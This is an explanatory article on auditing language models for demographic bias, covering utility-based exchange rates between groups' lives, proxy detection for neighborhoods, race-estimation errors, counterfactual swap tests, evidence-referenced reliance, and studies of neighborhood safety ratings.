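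That prediction is a useful test because it can fail. If the model chose South over North, its choices would form a cycle and no set of utilities could fit them well. Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred option in 92% of those pairs, compared with about 50% for a simulated model that answered at random. Larger models also tended to be more consistent than smaller ones. So the answers to this kind of question aren't just noise, although a model can also answer consistently when it has misunderstood the question.

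### From utilities to exchange rates

Utilities can also show how much of one thing a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. To measure this, the researchers used outcomes that combine a number with a category, such as saving 10 or 100 people from a particular country. For each category *X*, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities *N*:

U_X(*N*) = *a*_X × ln(*N*) + *b*_X

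Here ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling the number of people saved always adds the same amount of utility. The slope *a* measures how strongly the model responds to that number, and *b* is the utility of saving one person, since ln(1) is 0. The researchers dropped any category that the curve fitted poorly.

The exchange rate comes from setting two curves equal. If the slopes are the same, the number of people from *Y* that the model treats as equal to one person from *X* is

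exchange rate = e^((*b*_X − *b*_Y) / *a*)

For example, let *a* be 0.5, *b*_X be 1.00 and *b*_Y be −0.15. The difference of 1.15, divided by 0.5, is 2.3, and e^2.3 is about 10, so the model would treat about ten people from *Y* as equal to one from *X*. If the slopes differ, the rate also depends on how many people are involved.

If the slope *a* is 0.5 and the variances add up to 1, an exchange rate of ten to one means that the model would pick one person from *X* over one from *Y* 87% of the time. If *a* were 0.25, the same 87% would produce an exchange rate of about 100 to 1. A model that responds too weakly to the number of people can therefore look extremely biased even if its preference between the groups is moderate, so anyone who reports an exchange rate should report the slope as well.

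### Lives by country, race and sex

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It also treated about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. The researchers noted that the same model might deny such a ranking if asked directly, and concluded that the comparisons had revealed values that direct questions miss.

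The blogger Arctotherium (2025) applied a similar method to newer models and to race, sex and immigration status. Most models valued white lives less than those of other races and men's lives less than women's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued the lives of the other racial groups almost equally, but white lives at a twentieth of theirs. The differences by sex were usually smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man's life at about two-thirds of a woman's, while GPT-5 Mini valued a woman's life at more than four times a man's. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. A follow-up in November 2025 reported differences by political affiliation.

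If preferences like these affected hiring, they would be as unlawful as preferences in the other direction, since Title VII also protects white applicants and men. The results for immigrants raise doubts about what the method measures. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other category in the immigration test and "illegal aliens" below almost all of them. The two phrases refer to largely the same people, so the model can't have been valuing the people consistently and was probably responding to the connotations of the words. The same could happen with a neighborhood that some people call "downtown" and others "the inner city".

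### Does the wording create the preference?

One critic reran the original experiment with the researchers' own code and changed only the wording. In the original, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from a terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. The critic added to each option that the other group would die. The differences in how GPT-4o valued the groups then shrank sharply.

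| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Nigerian life, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| One American life, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| One Muslim life, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| One Christian life, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the original wording, about 6.2 American lives equaled one Japanese life. With the new wording, 1.7 did.

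The critic's explanation is that the model may have interpreted the options as two pieces of news rather than as a choice about whom to save. News that someone in Nigeria, where malaria is common, has survived the disease is simply good. The same news from the United States also suggests that malaria may be spreading there, which is bad. Someone could prefer the Nigerian news without thinking that a Nigerian life is worth more.

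The study's lead author replied that the prompts were meant to compare states of the world, and that learning some Americans had a terminal illness wouldn't be surprising, since people die of such illnesses everywhere. That answers the malaria example but doesn't explain why the ratio fell from 6.2 to 1.7 when the rerun spelled out the choice between lives. It shouldn't have fallen if the model had already interpreted the original question that way. The groups stayed in the same order, though, so the rerun is much stronger evidence against the size of the exchange rates than against the existence of some preference.

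In the version presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference later in 2025, Mazeika and colleagues moved the exchange rates to an appendix. They acknowledged that each model compares outcomes against its own assumptions about the world. If a model's assumptions include an existing cure for cancer, for instance, it may assign little utility to news of one. They wrote that this caused little distortion in practice. They had also translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors and relabeled the options, and the resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals.

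These checks support the overall ranking more than the exchange rates. The rephrased questions changed "prefer" to "select", for example, which doesn't clarify who dies. A correlation can also stay high while the exchange rates change a lot. The study's utilities range from about −3 to 3. With a slope of 0.5, if the utility gap between two groups shrank from 0.9 to 0.25, the exchange rate would fall from about 6 to about 1.6. That change in utility is small compared with the difference between a kayak and an asteroid strike, so it would barely affect a correlation across a varied list of outcomes.

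The lead author also said that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models reasoned before answering, and that the paper would soon include this result. The NeurIPS version doesn't include it, so the size of the effect remains unclear. The effect could matter a great deal to a lender, who can choose whether the model reasons about each application or gives a quicker, cheaper answer.

### Order effects, refusals and forced answers

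A model with no preference between two options still has to answer "A" or "B", and it often gives the same letter regardless of their order. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been close to indifferent between the car and around $3,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to default to "B" instead.

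If a researcher always listed North first, this habit alone could make GPT-4o appear to prefer North every time. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 50%, which correctly indicates no preference. The researchers found that averaging made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate. However, averaging can also hide a weak preference, because a model that slightly favors South may still answer "A" in both orders if its bias toward that letter is stronger, which again gives 50%.

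Discarding refusals can make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. Suppose a model declines to compare North with South in 90 of 100 trials, chooses North in eight and chooses South in two. If researchers discard the refusals, the model prefers North 80% of the time. If they count each refusal as a tie, the figure is 53%. Neither figure is clearly right, because a refusal may mean that the model has no preference or that its developer trained it not to reveal one. Researchers should at least report how often the model refused, and whether it refused more often for some neighborhoods than for others.

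The most direct way to avoid forced answers is to let the model say that it is indifferent. Khan and colleagues added this option to the comparisons from *Utility Engineering* and found that that paper's main results no longer held.

One argument for forced choice is that a neutral option gives the model an easy way to produce the answer its developers want. People who insist that they treat everyone equally sometimes don't, and a model that calls two groups equal might still rank their members differently when it screens applications. But whether forced answers are better evidence of what the model will do needs testing. If a model picks North over South only when it can't call them equal, the preference may never affect a decision that allows a tie. It could still matter when a lender has one loan to give and two similar applicants, because the model would have to pick one.

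### Extending the method to neighborhoods and occupations

The method can also be applied to options other than lives. A researcher could ask a model to choose between pairs of neighborhoods or occupations, fit a utility to each option, and check whether the utilities correlate with the demographic makeup of the people who live or work there.

A "good" neighborhood or occupation can mean many things, so the prompt has to name the quality that matters. If the concern is lending, the prompt should ask which neighborhood's applicants are more likely to repay a loan.

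The next step is a regression, which estimates how utility changes with one characteristic while holding others fixed. For neighborhoods, a simple version is

utility = α + β × (share of residents in group B) + γ × (median income) + error

The coefficient β is the one of interest. Take four invented neighborhoods:

| Neighborhood | Share in group B | Median income | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
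| Hill | 20% | $90,000 | 0.7 |
| Park | 40% | $60,000 | 0.0 |
| Mill | 60% | $70,000 | 0.1 |
| Dock | 80% | $40,000 | −0.6 |

Without income in the regression, β is −1.9. Hill and Dock differ by 60 percentage points in their share of group B, so this coefficient corresponds to a utility gap of 1.14. With variances that add up to 1, a gap of that size would lead the model to choose the neighborhood with fewer members of B about 87% of the time. With income included, β falls to −0.5, the gap to 0.3 and the figure to 62%. Most of the apparent preference against group B's neighborhoods was a preference for richer ones. (Four neighborhoods are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real study.)

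The estimates of −1.9 without controls and −0.5 with them are both valid, but they measure different things. If the neighborhoods have equal populations and everyone belongs to A or B, the average member of group A lives in a neighborhood with a utility of 0.24, and the average member of group B in one with a utility of −0.14. This gap of 0.38 is the same whether or not income explains it. The regression without controls is therefore better evidence of who would lose if someone acted on the ranking, which bears on whether a practice has a disparate impact. The regression with controls is better evidence of why the ranking looks as it does, which bears on whether the practice can be justified.

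A nonzero β in the regression with controls shows that the model's ranking follows group composition in a way that the chosen controls don't explain, but it doesn't show that the model responds to the group itself. For example, the model might favor places with short commutes, and group B might live farther out. Adding commuting time as a control might then bring β to zero. A nonzero β also doesn't show that the preference is unjustified, since the ranking might match real differences in repayment. To find out, the researcher would need to control for repayment rates, which are much harder to get than census data on income.

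A β of zero doesn't rule out discrimination either. Suppose the researcher controls for each neighborhood's reputation, using a score based on online reviews. If prejudice against group B lowered the reviews, the control would absorb the bias that the regression is supposed to detect. A good control matters to the decision and can be measured without relying on people's impressions of the neighborhood. Neighborhood income only partly meets this standard in lending decisions, because a lender can usually see the applicant's own income and has less need for the neighborhood's.

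Researchers can easily underestimate statistical uncertainty because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. Repetition makes the estimate of each neighborhood's utility more precise, but a study of 30 neighborhoods still has only 30 data points for estimating β, and effectively fewer if adjacent neighborhoods resemble each other. The model's training data may also contain nothing about some of the places except their names.

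β is also difficult to compare across models because the scale of the utilities depends on how variable each model's answers are. Mazeika and colleagues caution that utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable. Converting the coefficients into choice probabilities, like the 87% and 62% above, makes them easier to compare.

### From a ranking to a decision about a person

Even a well-measured ranking of neighborhoods may not predict how a model treats an applicant who lives in one. The ranking comes from questions that give the model only the neighborhoods. A loan application also contains income, debts and past payments, and these may matter so much that the neighborhood almost never changes the outcome. A model could choose one neighborhood over another in 95% of paired questions and still approve nearly the same people if their addresses were swapped.

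The reverse could also happen. A model might call the two neighborhoods equal when asked about them, perhaps because the question looks like a test of prejudice, but give South a lower score when it appears on the seventh line of an application. The tests of resumes without names showed that models can infer group membership from details such as hobbies. A survey question about hobbies wouldn't reveal how a model uses them to assess a candidate.

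Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities also predict answers outside the A-or-B format. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and counted how often the model named the option with the highest utility. The largest models named it more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance when there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still didn't predict a large share of the answers.

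The lead author argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does. The critic who reworded the prompts objected that no painting was at risk, and that models can probably tell a hypothetical question from a real emergency. The lead author replied that researchers can study how a model makes decisions even if it doesn't believe the scenario is real. In lending, the model's answer may be the decision itself, but that answer responds to a full application, and a question about two neighborhood names is a poor substitute. A utility ranking is better suited to choosing which of several hundred neighborhoods or occupations to test first in real applications.

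## How can an audit tell a proxy from useful evidence?

An audit of the lender's model has to test whether an applicant's neighborhood reveals their group, and then whether the model gives the neighborhood more weight than its predictive value supports. The two answers can differ, as with credit scores, which differ between groups but also predict repayment. A model may also have no good reason to use a field, even if that field reveals little about an applicant's group.

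### Does the field reveal the group?

Proxy capacity is how well a field reveals the group. Its most familiar measure is correlation, which is 0 for unrelated fields and 1 for a perfect match. In the lender's data, the correlation between neighborhood and group is 0.50. Another measure is mutual information, the average amount by which a field reduces uncertainty about the group. This uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The lender starts with 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether an applicant belongs to A or B, and learning the neighborhood removes 0.19 bits on average, about a fifth.

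Both measures are averages over everyone, so they can miss a value that few people have but that reveals which group they belong to. Very few women went to Wellesley, so the correlation between having a Wellesley degree and being a woman is close to zero. But an applicant who lists a Wellesley degree is almost certainly a woman.

Sharma therefore proposes a test of a field's most revealing value. The test flags a field if, for any of its values, the share of people who belong to the protected group reaches a threshold. (For a numerical field, the auditor first divides the numbers into ranges.) The threshold comes from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

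odds of membership, given the value = Bayes factor × odds of membership overall

The Bayes factor is the share of people in the group who have the value divided by the share of people outside it who do. In the lender's data, 77.8% of group B and 27.3% of group A live in South, so the Bayes factor is about 2.85. Learning that an applicant lives in South raises the odds that they belong to B from 0.82 (900 to 1,100) to 2.33 (700 to 300).

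An audit that flags any value whose holders are at least 95% from one group would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority. A 95% share means odds of 19 to 1, and the evidence needed to reach them depends on the size of the group. If the group is half the population, the overall odds are even, and a value needs a Bayes factor of 19. If the group is 3% of the population, the overall odds are 3 to 97, and the value needs a factor of about 614. For a group that makes up 80%, a factor of 4.75 is enough.

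Sharma fixes the Bayes factor instead and lets the threshold vary. If *k* is the required factor and *p* is the group's share of the population, the threshold is

T = *k* × *p* / (1 − *p* + *k* × *p*)

With *k* at 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that is half the population and 37% for one that is 3%.

To compare the measures, Sharma simulated fields for 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. The most revealing part of each field below had a Bayes factor of 19, so about 83% of the people in it belonged to the group.

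| Simulated field | Correlation | Mutual information | Highest group share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership rises steadily with the field | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.81 |
| Only a narrow range reveals membership | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.78 |
| Only one value, held by 1% of people, reveals it | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.74 |

An auditor who relied on correlation would miss the narrow range. The new test gives all three fields similar scores, but each score is slightly below the true 83%, so the test can miss a field right at the threshold.

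The same thing happens in a public set of US census records, where 94% of the 242 people working in private household service were women, compared with 33% of the whole dataset. The correlation between this occupation and being a woman is only 0.09. Being married and living with one's spouse correlates much more strongly with being a man, at 0.43. When the required factor is 19, the test flags the occupation, which has a factor of 21, but not marriage, which has a factor of 3.8.

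Which result is more useful depends on the harm. If a lender's model marked down household workers, the overall approval rate for women would barely change, because so few women have that job. Correlation is a better guide to gaps in overall approval rates than Sharma's test, which is more useful for checking whether a model could single out some members of a group, as the Wellesley graduate worries.

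If the required factor is 19, South would have to be 94% group B to count as a proxy, but it is only 70%. In another test, Sharma uses a factor of 3, the conventional minimum for evidence worth reporting. This lowers the threshold for group B to 71%, and South still falls just short. North is 80% group A, just above that group's threshold of 79%. Whether a neighborhood counts as a proxy therefore depends on the chosen factor.

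Sharma leaves the choice of threshold to the organization, and suggests using fields that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. Sharma works for Upstart, a lender that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. These ties don't affect the arithmetic, but they matter here because a lender that sets its own threshold has a reason to set it high.

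The test also examines one field at a time. With a threshold of 3, it would miss five independent clues that each double the odds, even though together they multiply the odds by 32. For a language model that reads free text, Sharma suggests training a classifier to estimate the applicant's group from the whole text, but didn't try this.

### Estimating the group from names and addresses

Calculating a Bayes factor requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many lenders don't collect that information. The usual substitute in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and address, using census data on the racial makeup of people with that surname and people living in that area.

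Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) give the formula in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. For two groups, it again amounts to multiplying odds. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, which is odds of 1.5. If one of them lives in South, the odds become 1.5 × 2.85, or about 4.3, a probability of 81%. If they live in North, the probability is 31%. In a real example, *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives someone named Diaz in ZIP code 90403 an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white.

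The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. That assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other.

The estimates are often wrong about individuals. Xin and colleagues tested a version that also uses first names. Their data covered about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and the method labeled 65% of the self-reported Black voters as Black and 32% as white. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) attributes part of the inaccuracy to the census, which often undercounts minorities and leaves many of their rarer surnames off its lists.

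The errors also differ by sex. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used voter files from six states and found that the method correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men and 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men and 79.0% of Hispanic women. One cause is that many women take their husband's surname, so the method can misclassify them if he is of another race. Dasanaike checked this with Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and shared it with a man of another race. The method correctly identified 10.9% of them by their current surname and 50.6% by their earlier one.

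These errors can distort the gap an audit is trying to measure. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how, using two neighborhoods much like North and South. If an auditor has only addresses, and labels everyone from North as group A and everyone from South as group B, the measured gap is 60% minus 30%, or 30 points, twice the true gap of 15. In the paper's example, a true gap of 40 points is measured as 100.

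They propose weighting people by probability instead. Since North is 80% group A, each applicant from North counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B. In the original example, this gives the correct gap of 15.2 points. But in the variation where the model also favors group A within North, the true gap is 18.4 points, while the weighted estimate stays at 15.2 because addresses alone can't show that the model treats neighbors differently. In real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that fixed labels generally overstated the gap and weighting tended to understate it.

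Estimating race from names as well doesn't make the direction of the error predictable. When Xin and colleagues compared average car insurance prices in North Carolina, using estimated instead of self-reported race raised the monthly difference between Black and white voters from $2.66 to $3.42 but lowered the difference between Asian and white voters from $2.04 to $1.77. *STRATA* (2025) cites a study of small-business lending in which such errors biased the measured approval gaps by up to 43%.

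BIRDiE, a standard statistical correction, may not help with neighborhoods. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that it overestimated racial gaps in outcomes that vary strongly by place. Approvals vary this way when a model favors North.

Testing the neighborhood itself is harder still. Sharma warns that the proxy test fails if the field being tested was also used to estimate group membership. If an auditor uses addresses to guess that people in South belong to B, the auditor learns very little by then finding that living in South predicts membership in B. Census counts avoid this circularity, but they describe South's residents, who may differ from the people who apply for loans.

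US regulators once relied heavily on these estimates. Chen and colleagues recount one case against a car lender that led to a $98 million fine and a dispute about whether the method exaggerated the harm. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has had less use for them since April 2026, when it finalized a rule that drops disparate impact from its enforcement of the credit discrimination law (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). But insurers may still need them under Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance.

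### What a swap can show

Once an auditor knows that a field reveals the group, the next step is to test how the model uses it. The standard method is the counterfactual swap, in which the auditor changes one detail of a case, keeps the rest, and records whether the model's answer changes.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of this kind, tested Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no questions about matters such as loans, visas and job offers. A language model wrote the questions, and varying the person's age, race and gender produced 9,450 prompts. Claude 2.0 was more likely to favor women, non-binary people and people who weren't white than it was to favor a 60-year-old white man, and it was less likely to favor people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt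 implied these traits only through a name.

Tamkin and colleagues treat a score of zero, which means the swap made no difference, as the absence of discrimination. That standard is natural for race, because the law restricts decisions based on race, but much less natural for a neighborhood. If changing the neighborhood on an application from South to North raises the chance of approval by 30 percentage points, the auditor knows that the model uses the neighborhood, but not whether 30 points is too much. Tamkin and colleagues couldn't have determined that from their swaps either, because the questions in the study had no correct answers.

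A score of zero on a swap test isn't always a good result. A model that ignored missed payments would score zero on a swap test of missed payments, but it would predict repayment poorly.

### How much reliance does the evidence support?

Suppose the lender's records show that 60% of applicants from North and 50% of those from South qualify, meaning they would repay, and that this 10-point difference holds within each group. The group gap is the difference in where the groups live, about 50.5 points, multiplied by the difference between the neighborhoods.

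| | North | South | Difference | Resulting group gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model approves | 60% | 30% | 30 points | 15.2 points |
| Applicants who qualify | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 5.1 points |

The evidence supports about 5 of the 15 points. The other 10 arise because the model gives the neighborhood three times as much weight as the evidence justifies.

This calculation depends on the difference between neighborhoods holding within each group. If 64% of group A and 44% of group B qualified in both neighborhoods, the neighborhoods' overall rates would still be 60% and 50%, but someone who already knew a person's group would learn nothing more about their chance of qualifying from the neighborhood. The 5 points would then measure how well the neighborhood stands in for group membership.

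The calculation also assumes that approval rates should match qualification rates. Many lenders use a cutoff instead. A lender who knew only the neighborhood, and approved everyone with at least a 55% chance of repaying, would approve all of North and none of South. The same 10-point difference in qualification rates would then support a 100-point difference in approval rates. Auditors therefore have to specify how evidence becomes a decision when they set an evidence reference, the amount of reliance that a field's predictive value supports.

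Wu and Xiao deal with this by giving the reference the same choices as the model. Each of their prompts describes two simulated patients and asks which one to treat first. Some fields always bear on how sick a patient is. The other fields are group-linked, meaning that their values shift with a group label that never appears in the prompt. Because Wu and Xiao generated the numbers, they knew exactly how much each field predicted and could control whether the group-linked fields were informative.

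To measure reliance, they changed only the group-linked values of one patient in each pair, replacing them with those the same patient would have had in the other group. Reliance is the resulting percentage-point change in how often the model chose that patient. They used 99 pairs for each condition and showed the model every pair in both orders.

They compared each model with two references. The first was the rule that generated the outcomes, which a decision-maker with complete information would follow. The second was a Bayesian linear regression fitted to the same 80 labeled patients that the model saw in its prompt. The regression is the fairer comparison, because 80 cases can suggest a pattern that isn't there.

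When the group-linked fields predicted nothing, the learner's reliance on them was zero, while the four language models' reliance ranged from 21 to 29 points.

Wu and Xiao then made the fields more predictive in four steps, which raised the learner's reliance from 0 to 23 points. The language models' reliance barely changed. If a model adjusted as much as the learner did, plotting its reliance against the learner's would give a slope of 1. The pooled slope for three of the models was 0.05. A repeated measurement of the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, gave a slope of 0.28, which is still far too low.

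An ordinary swap test would not show whether DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reliance was warranted. That reliance was 24 points when the evidence supported none, and 21 points when the evidence supported 23. An auditor who measured only the swaps would have reported nearly the same result both times, although the reliance was almost entirely unwarranted in the first case and about right in the second.

### Labels, names and examples

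Part of the excess came from how the prompt displayed the fields. Wu and Xiao sorted each group-linked field's values into four bins and labeled the bins either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, which predicted nothing, but the levels looked like a scale.

A separate test without labeled examples used group-linked fields whose names referred to neighborhoods and occupations, such as "community health index", instead of sounding like lab results. All figures are in percentage points.

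| Model | Reliance on numbers | Reliance on levels | Reliance on codes | Drop in reliance with social names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 15.2 |

All four models relied more on levels than on codes, although for DeepSeek the difference could be chance. Deprivation scores, income bands and credit tiers are also ordered scales, and they tend to track group membership. A lender that describes South as a "tier 4 area" may cause the model to mark it down for reasons unrelated to repayment. The lender can check for this by replacing the tiers with codes and rerunning the same applications.

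Giving the fields social names made every model rely on them less. Developers may have trained the models to be careful with such fields, but the names also have meanings of their own. A patient from an area with a high "community health index" sounds healthier, but the prompt said that higher values were worse. Relying less on the fields was not always an improvement either. When they did predict risk, the social names led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to give them 10 to 12 points less weight than the outcome rule supported.

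Any caution the names produced in Sonnet mostly disappeared once the prompt included the 80 labeled patients. Sonnet's reliance on fields with social names rose from about −1 to 18.6 points, although the fields still had no predictive value. The reliance was 15.7 points even when Wu and Xiao constructed the examples so that these fields had no correlation with the outcome. A lender who adds past cases to a prompt to make the model more accurate should therefore repeat the audit afterwards.

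Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. With two different sets of examples, Sonnet chose the wrong patient about equally often, in 27.3% and 25.8% of pairs, but its reliance was 10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other.

### Does this carry over to real records?

Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on real hospital data from 1999 to 2008. The model had to decide which of two discharged patients to call first, based on their risk of returning to the hospital. Two fields were linked to race, how the patient had been admitted and who paid the bill, and the outcome rule used neither. Replacing these fields with values typical of the other racial group changed Sonnet's choices by only about 0.2 points on average over 1,200 pairs.

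That is reassuring, but the replacement changed the entry in either field for only 379 of the 1,200 patients. So Wu and Xiao ran a check in which they changed every patient's payer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. This time they made Medicaid count in the outcome rule, enough to warrant a shift of 10.4 points, but Sonnet's choices shifted by 40.3. The model can clearly use the payer field, and when the contrast was stark it gave the field almost four times the warranted weight. The result comes from one model, one dataset and one pair of payers.

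The simulated results may partly reflect a general weakness: language models may be bad at extracting weights from a table of numbers, and may give too much weight to *any* useless field. The study can't rule this out, because every useless field in it was linked to the group. With 12 fields and 80 examples, Sonnet chose the wrong patient in about 30% of pairs, compared with 2% for the statistical learner. The learner had an advantage, because Wu and Xiao built in the correct assumption that risk is a weighted sum of the fields. When the prompt stated the weights outright, Sonnet followed them and its reliance on the useless fields fell to exactly zero.

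A model that overweights useless fields in general will still disadvantage one group if some of those fields track group membership. But this problem needs a different remedy, since training the model to be more careful about race wouldn't teach it to weigh the fields in a table correctly.

A lender could run the same kind of audit on its own loans. It would put 80 past applications with known outcomes into the prompt, swap the neighborhoods in new applications, and compare the resulting changes in the model's judgments with those from a simple regression fitted to the same 80 cases.

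### Following the causal paths

An auditor can also trace how group membership affects a decision, instead of judging how much weight a field deserves. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus and colleagues have the auditor draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For the lender, one path might run from group to neighborhood to approval, and another from group to income to approval.

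The auditor then decides which variables may legitimately carry the influence of group membership, which Kilbertus and colleagues call resolving variables. If income is a resolving variable but neighborhood isn't, influence through income is acceptable and influence through neighborhood counts as unresolved discrimination. They define proxy discrimination separately, as occurring when changing the proxy, and letting everything that depends on it change too, alters the model's decisions. This avoids having to imagine a change to someone's race, which is harder than imagining a change of address because it's hard to say what else about the person would be different.

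The two approaches give different results for the lender. If the auditor classifies neighborhood as a proxy, any effect on approvals is too much, even if people from North repay more often. Under an evidence reference, a preference of 10 points is acceptable but 30 is too many. The first approach suits a field that the law forbids lenders to use, while the evidence reference suits one that they may use if it predicts repayment.

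Causal diagrams make an auditor's assumptions visible but don't show that they are right. Whether income should count as a resolving variable is a moral and legal question that data can't settle. The arrows are also often uncertain. Suppose that living in South lowers people's incomes because most employers are on the other side of town. A swap that changes the address but not the income will miss that part of the neighborhood's effect. Wu and Xiao avoided this uncertainty by building the population themselves, which a lender can't do.

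### What if the yardstick is biased?

An evidence reference is only as reliable as the outcome it is based on. Wu and Xiao take the outcome as given, which is reasonable in a simulation, but outcomes in real records may themselves reflect discrimination.

Sometimes the records measure the wrong thing. Past loan approvals can reflect loan officers' prejudice, and arrest counts depend partly on where the police patrol. A model that closely followed such records would show no excess reliance, even though the records are flawed.

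A lender can influence repayment, even though a missed payment is a fact and not someone's opinion. Suppose that 60% of applicants in each neighborhood would repay on equal terms, but the lender has always charged people in South more interest, which caused a sixth of the people there who would have repaid to default. The records would show a repayment rate of 50% in South and 60% in the other neighborhood. The audit would then accept 5 points of the group gap as evidence, although the lender's higher interest charges created them.

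The lender can reply that the losses were real, and that a bank has to plan for what borrowers will do, whatever the reason. This reply is fair when the cause is outside the lender's control, such as a factory closure or decades of segregation. An audit can't settle whether group B should bear the consequences of that history, which is a question for legislators and courts. The reply is much weaker when the lender caused the difference, because the records are then poor evidence of how people in South would repay a loan on fair terms.

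An audit can still show that a model relies too much on neighborhood when the outcome it uses is biased. If discrimination made South's repayment look worse than it would otherwise have been, the true difference between the neighborhoods is less than 10 points, and a 30-point preference for North is even harder to defend. But the auditor couldn't trust a passing result, because a model that favored North by exactly 10 points would pass despite the smaller true difference.

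Bias can also work in the other direction. If loan officers approved applicants from South only when their finances were exceptionally good, the borrowers from South in the lender's records would repay better than South's applicants in general. The records would then understate the real difference in repayment, and some of the model's apparent excess might be justified. To find out, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay.

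## What do tests of neighborhood judgments show?

People ask chatbots whether an area is safe before they rent there or walk home at night. These safety judgments are convenient to audit because researchers can roughly check them against the crime records that cities publish. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) used such records to test whether language models rate neighborhoods as more dangerous when more Black or Hispanic people live there, and whether crime explains any difference.

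### The name, the coordinates or both

Nguyen and Lin asked seven models how safe it is to walk alone at night in each of 186 neighborhoods, 77 in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles. The models answered with a whole number from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). One version of the question gave the neighborhood's name, another gave only a latitude and longitude, and a third gave both.

Whole-number ratings hide small differences, so the researchers averaged the ten possible answers, weighting each by the probability that the model assigned to it. A model that put 60% on a 6 and 40% on a 5 would get a rating of 5.6. The models rarely refused to answer. On average, each put at least 99% of its probability on a number.

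A model that rates danger by location should give varied ratings even when it is given only coordinates. In Chicago, however, six of the seven models rated nearly every set of coordinates the same, with standard deviations of 0.15 points or less. With neighborhood names, the standard deviations ranged from 0.20 to 1.67. GPT-4o was the exception, with a standard deviation of 0.67 for coordinates and 1.49 for names.

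The neighborhood names carried real information about crime. In Chicago, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighborhoods with more violent crime per resident, and in Los Angeles six of them clearly did. GPT-4o's ratings had the strongest rank correlation with violent crime in Chicago, at −0.80. Someone who relied on its ratings would avoid many of the places with the most recorded violence. It is harder to determine whether neighborhoods with larger shares of Black or Hispanic residents also get lower ratings than their crime rates explain.

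### Los Angeles

Nguyen and Lin used a regression to test how the ratings that the models gave based on neighborhood names alone varied with the share of Hispanic residents (in Los Angeles) or Black residents (in Chicago), controlling for the violent crime rate and the logarithm of income. The coefficient β is the number of points by which the rating changes when that share rises by one standard deviation.

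In Los Angeles, β was negative for all seven models, and chance doesn't easily explain any of these results. For GPT-4o-mini it was −0.44. If two neighborhoods have the same crime rate and average income, but one is 11% Hispanic and the other 78% (a difference of about 2.6 standard deviations), the regression predicts that GPT-4o-mini will rate the second 1.14 points lower. According to Nguyen and Lin, the difference in crime alone between the city's safest and most dangerous neighborhoods changes the model's rating by about the same amount. The predicted gap between the first two neighborhoods is 1.35 points for DeepSeek V4 and 1.62 for Qwen2.5-14B.

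Regression treats the effect of crime on ratings as linear, which may be wrong, so Nguyen and Lin also compared neighborhoods in pairs. They matched each neighborhood that was at least 50% Hispanic with one that was at most 25% Hispanic and had nearly the same violent crime rate. An algorithm chose the set of pairs with the smallest total difference in crime rates, and the researchers discarded any pair whose rates still differed by more than half a standard deviation, leaving 28 pairs. In all seven models, the more Hispanic neighborhood got the lower rating on average. When the models were given only coordinates, the gap disappeared for every model except GPT-4o.

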